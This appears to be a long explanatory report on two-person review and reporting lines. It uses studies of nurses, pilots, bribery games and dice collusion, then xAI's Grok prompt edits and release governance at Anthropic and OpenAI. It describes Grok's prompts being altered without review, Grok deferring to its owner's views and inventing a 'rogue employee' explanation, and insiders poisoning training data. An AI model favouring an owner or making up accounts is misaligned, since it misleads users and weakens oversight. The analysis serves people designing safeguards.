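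In a later survey, *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 nurses, asking about a recent order they had thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused the order felt more personally responsible for the outcome than those who had obeyed. The survey relied on memory, and nurses who refused a dangerous order have a reason to remember feeling responsible.

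### The effect of one ally

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied pressure from equals in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on roughly a third of those trials. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, participants agreed with the group only about a quarter as often.

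Asch's participants had nothing to gain by agreeing and no boss present, so his result may not carry over directly to an order from a manager. But it fits Rank and Jacobson's finding about nurses who could consult colleagues. A reviewer who can ask another reviewer for an opinion without going through the author's manager has a chance of finding an ally. If the manager has already spoken to everyone the reviewer might ask, the reviewer could instead face a unanimous group, as Asch's participants did when they had no ally.

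### First officers who did not challenge the captain

An airliner's captain is in command, but the captain and first officer usually take turns flying. The pilot who isn't flying watches for errors and is supposed to point them out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators had found the crew at least partly responsible.

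The investigators identified 302 errors. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge the other pilot, and these occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. About 90% of the errors that went unchallenged had caused or contributed to the accident. Most often, the captain had failed to make a necessary decision and nobody had objected. In one accident, the captain did not work out how long the remaining fuel would last.

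The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. If captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally, this suggests that first officers find it harder to challenge captains than captains do to challenge first officers. But captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions, so they could have been flying in more of the accidents even if first officers spoke up freely. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job, so inexperience may have mattered as much as rank.

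NTSB acknowledged that investigators often could not tell whether a pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Missing an error is a failure of attention, while keeping quiet may be deference, and the two need different remedies. The study also covered only accidents, so it does not count the flights on which a first officer spoke up and no accident followed.

Other evidence suggests that distraction accounts for much of the problem. Dismukes studied 107 incident reports and found 35 in which the monitoring pilot had been too busy with other duties to catch an error in time. Paperwork and programming the flight computer were common distractions.

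In the accident data, crews who had been awake longer also made more errors. The NTSB compared six crews who had been awake for more than 13 hours on average with six who had been awake for about five. The first group made 12.2 errors per accident and the second made 8.7, and nearly all of the difference came from things the crews failed to do. Twelve crews are too few for a firm estimate, but tired reviewers may likewise be more likely to skip a check than to do one wrongly.

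The agency wanted airlines to let pilots practise objecting. It suggested that the flying pilot could deliberately make a mistake in a simulator, so that the trainee in the other seat had something to catch and challenge. Otherwise, a good pilot might fly without error and the trainee would never practise speaking up.

### Two officials who could each block a bribe

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, another name for the two-person rule. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people at the University of Munich. Participants played a bribery game whose instructions never used the word "bribery".

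In the simplest version, one player was a briber and another an official. The game had three steps:

1. The briber offered between 0 and 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the sum.
2. The official could reject the offer, keeping the original amount and giving the rest to the public, or accept it and keep the tripled sum.
3. An official who had accepted could spend 4 units to do the briber a favour. This earned the briber 16 units and cost the public 24. The official could also keep the money and do nothing, which cost the public only 4.

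The public was either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders, which received a smaller donation when players did damage. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, so an official who did a favour in return for a bribe could hope for another bribe. The most common bribe was 5 units. If the official accepted it and did the favour, both players finished the round with 23 units.

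In the other versions, two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The deal failed if they did not agree after that, so either official could stop a corrupt deal by continuing to refuse it.

| Arrangement | Deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
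| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the tripled bribe | 42% |

Adding an official with a veto raised the deals' success rate by well over half. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% of them.

The protection often failed because officials who first objected later gave in. In the full-bribe version, the officials initially disagreed on 51 of 160 deals, and 37 of those still went through. In the shared-bribe version, they initially disagreed on 93 of 240, and 49 went through. If every official who first objected had held out, and nothing else had changed, the success rates would have been 24% and 22%, slightly lower than with one official.

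Messages between the officials were mostly about profit, and only about one statement in eight mentioned harm to others. When someone raised such harm, an argument for keeping the briber happy usually followed in the same conversation, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

However, an official who objected at the last step was not necessarily honest, because they had already accepted the money and refusing the favour saved them their share of its cost. The partner may have talked them out of cheating the briber rather than out of protecting the public. The officials also could not be caught, and refusing would have lost them future bribes. The experiment is therefore strongest as a warning about approvers who profit together from saying yes. Two engineers whose bonuses depend on the same launch date are in a similar position, though they would not usually think of the bonus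 as a bribe.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that requiring two people on the briber's side to decide on a bribe made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A second person therefore does not always make corruption worse, and the effect may depend on who benefits from the deal and how.

### Why pairs lied more than individuals

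*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) used a game that more closely resembles a change request and its approval. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private, and also reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. They played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

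Honest players would match one time in six. The researchers could not see individual rolls, but they could tell when a pair reported matches far too often. In the main version, pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. Half of the B players reported a match every time, which an honest player would almost never do.

| Who played | Matches reported |
|---|---|
| Honest players, in theory | 16.7% |
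| One person rolling twice and keeping the earnings | 55% |
| Pair; B earns a fixed €1 whatever happens | 41.5% |
| Pair; B earns €1 for any match | 61% |
| Pair; both earn the value of the match | 81.5% |

Paying B a fixed sum cut reported matches roughly in half. B no longer gained by lying, much as a reviewer on a fixed salary gains nothing when a change passes. But B players still reported matches at about two and a half times the honest rate, even though only A profited from these lies. Many people lied for a stranger they had met through a computer, so a fixed salary would probably not remove loyalty between colleagues who share an office.

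Fixing A's pay instead had nearly the same effect, although only B could complete a match. An organisation might therefore reduce collusion by changing the author's incentives as well as the reviewer's. Weisel and Shalvi later repeated the main comparison in Britain with similar results. Pairs there lied somewhat less when everyone received an extra £2 a round regardless of the outcome, though the difference was marginally significant.

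Sharing a gain can make dishonesty easier because a lie that also pays someone else can feel generous, and because the honest choice takes money from a partner. In the main version of the dice game, a B player who truthfully reported a different number from A's left A with nothing. Someone rolling alone gave up only their own money by being honest.

Sharing the guilt may also make lying easier, because neither player has to tell the whole lie. A reports one false number, and B can think of their own part as just going along. All 5 B players whose partner reported a six every time reported a match every time, compared with 5 of the 15 others. Weisel and Shalvi interpret A's obvious lying as an invitation that helps B justify lying too.

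The evidence on guilt is weaker than the evidence on gain because the dice game varied only the payments. Schikora also gives a reason to doubt that two officials who share a bribe each feel only half the guilt. Bribers sent larger sums when two officials shared the bribe, and he suggests that part of the increase compensated each official for carrying full moral responsibility.

### Whether the finding holds more widely

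*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments involving 10,923 people. Its definition of collaborative dishonesty covers groups that decide together and groups in which one person acts after another, as when someone writes a report and colleagues approve it. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. Two approvers who have worked together for years may therefore be a greater risk than two who have just met.

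Groups also lied more when the rewards were larger, and less when their lies harmed someone outside the group. The effect of harm gives some reason to expect reviewers to object when they can see whom a bad change would hurt, but less reason when the victims are distant, as they would be if poisoned training data changed an AI model's answers to millions of strangers.

About 78% of the decisions in the analysis came from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's dice task, and none of the experiments punished lying. Groups lied less in field studies than in laboratories, so the dice game's lying rates are probably poor estimates for a workplace.

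People can also think less of a reviewer who checks their honesty more often. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) assigned each participant a leader who could verify the participant's self-reported performance. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained these benefits when the cheating helped both the participant and the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense.

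The results differ when the second person's job is to report wrongdoing. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose it. In Schikora's game, by contrast, the second person shared in the corrupt deal and had no one to report it to.

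Leib has suggested that organisations act on small lies before they spread, and forgive people who report dishonesty they took part in. Forgiveness could help a reviewer who approved a bad change under pressure and later regrets it. If the company would dismiss them for the approval, they have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed the research and found too little good evidence to conclude that two checkers prevented more errors or harm than one.

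One reason may be that the second check is seldom independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give about 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a double check, only about 1% of doses received an independent one. In more than nine cases out of ten, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse had calculated it. Errors were about as common after these required checks as when nurses skipped or did not complete them.

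The study was observational, and nurses may have been more careful about completing checks on the most difficult medicines, which could hide some benefit. Where a double check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. Nurses may have checked more attentively when they chose to check, or those doses may have differed in other ways.

When two reviewers rely on each other, the second check can lose all its benefit. Suppose one person working alone misses 10% of errors. If two people each relax and miss 30%, 9% of errors will get past both when their misses are unrelated. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two reviewers gives 19.5%, nearly twice what one careful person would miss.

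A software reviewer is usually in the same position as a second nurse who has already heard the dose, because the reviewer starts by reading the author's note on what the change does and why it is safe. For an important data set, the reviewer could instead receive only the file, write down what it seems likely to teach the model, and then read the author's explanation. This takes longer, but a mismatch between the two descriptions would be worth investigating.

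### Hiding the author's name at Google

*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (2021), by Emerson Murphy-Hill and colleagues, describes an experiment at Google that hid the author's name in more than 5,000 code reviews by 300 engineers. Reviewers paid less attention to differences in power between themselves and the author, but they could often guess who the author was. Anonymity also made it harder for reviewers and authors to settle questions by talking.

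The researchers recommended letting reviewers reveal the author's name when they needed it, and suggested revealing it to everyone after the review to preserve a record of who wrote the change. But the experiment did not include authors trying to get harmful code approved. Such an author, or a manager who wants a change approved, could tell the reviewer whose change it is.

Anonymity is probably most useful for ordinary changes in a large company, where a reviewer might otherwise go easy on a senior engineer without being asked to. It offers much less protection in a small AI team, where perhaps three people could have written a given training configuration.

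### What a separate reporting line would remove

None of these experiments changed who managed the second person, so they cannot directly measure the effect of a separate reporting line, but they help identify the problems it is likely to solve.

| Reason for not objecting | Likely effect of a separate reporting line | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to rank | Removes the fear that the author's manager will harm the reviewer's career, but not respect for status or expertise | Practice in objecting, a colleague to consult, hidden author names |
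| Loyalty to colleagues | Reduces shared rewards and daily contact, but people may still favour someone they like | Pay that does not depend on approval, rotation, someone outside who receives reports |
| Reliance on the other's care | Little or none | A separate check before the reviewer sees the author's conclusions |
| Fatigue | None, unless the reviewer also gets a lighter workload | Time set aside for review, fewer requests per person |

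A separate reporting line most clearly removes one cause of deference, which is fear for one's career. The hospital and cockpit studies mostly concern other causes. The doctor was not usually the nurse's manager, and in the NTSB study, 11 of the 15 crews for which investigators had this information were on their first day together. A company that moves its reviewers to another department would still need to give them the expertise and support to disagree with a well-known author.

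A company could measure deference by adapting the simulator exercise. It could plant known faults in test changes that the system cannot release and, with both people's consent, attach a junior engineer's or a director's name to each change at random. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 faults under the junior engineer's name and 30 of 50 under the director's, the difference would rarely arise by chance. Fatigue or lack of skill would be unlikely to explain it, because the faults and reviewers were assigned at random. If reviewers missed just as many faults under both names, the company should look first at their workload and methods. The test would not detect the effect of a director telephoning a reviewer.

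## Changes to Grok's instructions at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on X, the social network he controls. Twice in 2025, users discovered that someone had changed Grok's instructions on a subject that mattered to Musk, and xAI disowned the change both times. On other occasions, Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers, and xAI then changed the chatbot's instructions in the direction he wanted.

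### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation with a chatbot. The model reads it together with the user's question, and both affect the answer. Editing the prompt can change answers from the next conversation onwards without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The engineer with the tax conversations must wait for a training run before customers see any effect. If she could edit the system prompt instead, one added sentence about tax rates would reach every user within minutes. But a prompt is also much easier to review than a training file because it is fairly short and in plain language. A reviewer can read all of it, and an instruction that favours the owner is hard to disguise.

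Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts editing a prompt with a harder method, which Anthropic used in 2024 to make a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and amplify them. Editing a prompt takes no such research, though the editor may not know what else the new words will affect.

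### February 2025: sources on Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Some of Grok's earlier answers had named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the new instruction, according to VentureBeat.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He promised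 no new controls, but said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open.

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review. Another user replied that they could not and accused Babuschkin of damage control, but offered no evidence. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) instead says the change was reportedly missed during review before a larger update went live.

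Both accounts could be true if the employee slipped the line into a larger update and the reviewer overlooked it. But they point to different faults. If nobody reviewed the line, xAI needed a system that blocks unapproved prompts from loading. If a reviewer read the update and let through a line naming the company's owner, xAI needed a reviewer who was more careful or more willing to object. xAI does not appear to have published any record showing whether anyone reviewed the line.

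Babuschkin worked for Musk, so his statement clearing Musk has the same weakness as the JPMorgan task force's findings about Jamie Dimon. But no public evidence contradicts him, and an employee can act to please an owner without being ordered to.

In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and instead said the question was hard to settle. The reporter got the same answer when he rephrased the question, so he suspected a deliberate change. If he was right, xAI had achieved much the same result as with the February line, but this time the article mentions no statement disowning the change.

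### May 2025: "white genocide" in South Africa

On 14 May, for several hours, Grok's replies on X repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute the idea that white farmers there face violence on the scale of genocide. Users had asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary or the new name of a streaming service. They noticed at once and shared screenshots. Platformer reported that someone later deleted many of the replies.

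xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. It said that at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI made three promises:

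- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

No one has publicly identified who ordered or approved the May change. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a later summary of a New York Times analysis, attributes it to a staff member acting alone, but xAI named no one and did not say how many people took part. Grok produced replies blaming a "rogue employee", but those replies are not evidence, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt and may produce a made-up answer.

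Musk grew up in South Africa and has often shared similar claims, including several on the day after the incident. That is a reason to suspect him, but it does not show that he gave an order. The word "circumvented" could equally describe an engineer who edited the live prompt directly or a manager who told an engineer to skip the review.

The promise of additional checks left out who would do the reviewing, so approval by a teammate of the author would satisfy it.

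### July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinion

Shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. In *Grok*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on X, and it answered "Israel".

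The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on both sides.

Willison found nothing in the system prompt or the search instructions that told Grok to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok had inferred that Musk's opinion was relevant because xAI built Grok and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI then added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

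If that explanation is right, a reviewer could have read every line of the prompt and found nothing wrong. The behaviour showed up only when someone asked a political question and read the search trace. It resembled a secret loyalty in effect, but nobody appears to have added it on purpose.

### Changes that followed Musk's complaints

In June 2025 a user on X objected to Grok's answer that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, according to The Decoder, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI also used the new prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

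Another complaint was about Grok's answer that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WUSF (2025) reported that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a subject on which Musk has campaigned.

The New York Times tested how much such edits changed Grok's answers. Its reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using a different past xAI system prompt each time. When asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not pick a side under the 16 May prompt, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

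By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Prompt edits therefore gave xAI only rough control. The reporters also tried a version sold to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This suggests the slant came mainly from the prompts rather than training.

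The edits also had effects that xAI did not want. In early July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but by 15 July had restored an earlier prompt containing that instruction.

The timing suggests that xAI was acting on Musk's complaints. Fortune thought it unclear whether he was driving the changes, and no public record shows who approved them. But unlike in May, xAI did not call these edits unauthorised, and it put the instruction back after a scandal.

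### The 2023 change to the ranking of Musk's posts

The evidence of a direct order is much clearer from February 2023, when X was still called Twitter and Musk was its chief executive. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* draws on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events.

President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got nearly 29 million views, while Musk's got just over 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the San Francisco area that night to demand answers from his engineers. His deputies had told the engineers that they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. The threat was believable because Musk had recently fired a principal engineer who told him that people were losing interest in him.

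About 80 people worked on the project. By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that let Musk's posts skip the usual filters and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. He tested it by posting during calls with the engineers.

The chief executive may have had a legitimate complaint. Some engineers estimated that his posts appeared about half as often as they should have under Twitter's ordinary rules, and many users had blocked or muted him. But a fault in the ranking would have justified fixing it for everyone affected, not giving him a special score.

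Platformer does not describe any formal review of the code. A review by another engineer would probably have made little difference. Twitter had 80 people on the project, so it had plenty of possible reviewers, but this was a common-cause failure because they all faced the same threat.

Users noticed Musk's posts filling their feeds, in some cases a dozen or more, but could not see why. The multiplier became public only because people talked to reporters. After the uproar, Musk hinted at adjustments. Twitter lowered the multiplier but did not remove it, at least in the days that followed.

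### Whether xAI kept publishing its prompts

xAI published its prompts on GitHub after the May incident, and in late 2025 it was still more open than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not.

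The published record had gaps even then. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic answers of July 2025 on a prompt containing the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that those words never appeared in the published prompt history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that it publish each one automatically when it went into use.

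xAI then seems to have stopped updating the published prompts. On a September 2026 copy of its GitHub page, the last change to the Grok prompts is dated 18 November 2025, although other projects had been updated in September 2026. xAI may not have changed the prompts in those ten months, but it changed them several times in July 2025 alone. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company still publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

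Old prompts can still be useful to outsiders. In January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, reporters read its published safety instructions. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, xAI had written in them that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage, and it had not updated them for two months. The reporters could not tell from GitHub alone whether Grok was still using exactly that text.

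### Reports from 2026 about review at xAI

No public account appears to explain who must now approve a change to Grok's prompt, or whether that person can refuse one that Musk wants. The reports published in 2026 are about safety work more generally, and most come from former employees.

The Washington Post reported in February that xAI had loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks, while Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. xAI's safety team had only a few people at the time, according to HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, a summary of the investigation. According to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The claim is hard to check because the former employee was anonymous.

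Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders. These are one side's claims about one employee. If a court accepts them, his colleagues would have good reason to be careful about objecting.

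xAI also let a review process lapse on another product. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examine its AI-written encyclopedia, where the review of edits stopped without any announcement. Grokipedia's edits are separate from Grok's prompts, so this is only weak evidence about how xAI reviews the latter.

### Evading review and passing it

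| Change | What is known about review | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of Musk's posts, 2023 | The chief executive demanded a fix under threat of dismissal | Crowded feeds, then people who spoke to reporters |
| Sources on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Skipped or missed, depending on the account | The text of the prompt |
| "White genocide", May 2025 | Circumvented, according to xAI | Replies that had nothing to do with the questions |
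| "Politically incorrect" answers, July 2025 | No sign that anyone evaded it | Musk's own posts, the published prompts and tests of the answers |

xAI could prevent most changes that evade review by having Grok load only prompts that a second person has approved. Even an approver on the author's own team would help. The same lock would do nothing about the 2023 multiplier or, probably, the July instructions. An approver who worked for Musk would have had every reason to approve them, and the log would then show two names and a properly reviewed change.

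The February and May changes are examples of evaded review only if xAI's account is accurate. The company called them unauthorised after the public found them and objected. It might have said the same about a change that a senior person ordered and then regretted. A log of who requested, made and approved each edit would help settle this if someone outside the company could read it.

Users found the February line by reading Grok's prompt. It would have been hard to detect from Grok's answers, because users rarely notice a missing source. In May, xAI had not yet begun publishing prompts on GitHub, but users could tell from the answers that something was wrong. A subtler instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

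Publicity led xAI to quickly reverse the two changes it disowned, but had less effect on the changes Musk wanted. Twitter reduced his multiplier but kept it, and xAI restored the "politically incorrect" instruction within days. Outsiders could read that instruction, measure its effect and criticise it, but they could not refuse it.

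## Who can refuse a change or release at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for deciding whether to release a model. Senior executives at each company make that decision, and directors can sometimes block or reverse it. Neither company appears to have published a rule on who must approve an individual change to training data, and no public account explains who must approve a change to Grok.

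### Changes to training data

Anthropic's published two-person rule covers access to a model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee logs in with a physical security key and then needs a second person's authorisation for temporary access. Anthropic recommended a similar rule in 2023, but did not limit it to the weights.

Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes. It has no career to risk by objecting to a change, but Anthropic, which employs the programmers, also trains Claude and writes its instructions.

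These measures mainly defend against theft. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the measures address, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It was most worried that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it reasoned that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to an employee who poisons training data, because they don't need to steal anything.

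Anthropic's later plans come closer to reviewing data. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company plans to log all critical AI-development activities and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training data that conflicts with the public document describing how Claude should behave. Such a search could catch training conversations that steer users towards a business partner's tax software. But it would happen after someone had made the change, and the policy does not specify who would receive the alert, which would achieve little if it went only to the manager who ordered the change.

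OpenAI has published even less on this subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased model weights. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. Both reviews look at a whole model, long after an engineer has added a particular file.

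An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI with 4,000 tax conversations may well need a colleague's approval to use them, since software teams commonly require such approval. Outsiders can't tell whether that colleague could be a teammate or what would happen if they refused.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The report covers the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead.

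After approving a report, the two send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal criticism. Anthropic set up the trust to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

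The policy requires the chief executive and the officer to make the decision together, but does not specify what happens if they disagree. If the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer thinks it is too dangerous, the release, read literally, lacks one of its two approvals. But the officer is an employee, and the policy does not require the board or the trust to consent to the officer's replacement. The head of internal audit at a company that follows the profession's standards has more protection, because the board must authorise their removal.

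If the chief executive or the officer refuses to approve a report, the board might not hear about the disagreement, because the duty to inform directors begins only once both have approved it. The officer could still tell the board, but doing so could harm the working relationship with the chief executive.

The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This is the policy's clearest veto for people outside the chief executive's authority. But someone has to judge whether the argument plays "a major role", and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties. The directors and trustees receive the report in any case, so they could object if they thought the executives had misjudged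 the argument's role.

Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, but it must publish a separate risk analysis if it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports. The policy does not clearly extend the board's and trust's veto to these analyses. If only employees use the model, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The next Risk Report must examine whether such internal deployments still look reasonable.

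An officer who wants to refuse also has fewer fixed rules to cite than before. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it can still pause in other cases, but a refusal would then depend on the officer's judgement and ability to persuade the chief executive.

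The executives can propose changes to the policy but cannot adopt them without the board's approval. The board consults the trust before approving a change, but the trust has no veto.

### Outside reviewers and the trust

On 29 April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Anthropic still selects the reviewers and consults the board about them. Its log of changes to the policy also records a new requirement to brief the trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

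Unless the trust requests an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. One way a model can cross the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Less capable models could still be dangerous in other ways, so the trust's power lets it request reviews in many cases where they would not otherwise be required.

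Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with its staff. As an example of reviewers to avoid, Anthropic gives teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continuing to work with it and similar companies. A firm that earned 80% of its revenue from AI companies might still qualify. The policy does not set the reviewers' fee or require anyone other than Anthropic to pay it.

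The outside reviewers may give their opinion after the executives have acted. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the outside review before the board's review, but has not promised to.

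If the reviewers conclude that a model is too dangerous, they can publish their disagreement. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict their criticism of the report or the company's conduct. The policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw the model or answer the criticism. Publicity could still put pressure on the directors, particularly if the employees who have read the full report agree with the reviewers. The policy requires at least 200 employees to read it.

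About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. The firm's work would resemble a review Anthropic did of itself in 2024, which found that one set of evaluations finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

### Reporting a breach of the policy

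Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect reporters from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate.

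The policy makes no similar provision for a report about the chief executive. An executive who does not work for the officer may still work for the chief executive. An employee could approach a director, and the quarterly updates should eventually bring the complaint to the board, but someone inside the company writes those updates. In March 2026, Anthropic published a fuller policy on reporting and retaliation that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could help a reviewer who is unsure whether an order is improper and does not want to accuse anyone.

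Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise a company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This helps people after they leave, but it does not give current data reviewers any power to hold back a file.

### Controls on the chief executive

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for controls that limit how far employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", can get round the rules on using AI inside the company. The controls also cover people with the most technical access. The same entry in the policy's table of safety measures mentions the danger that insiders might modify a model without authorisation.

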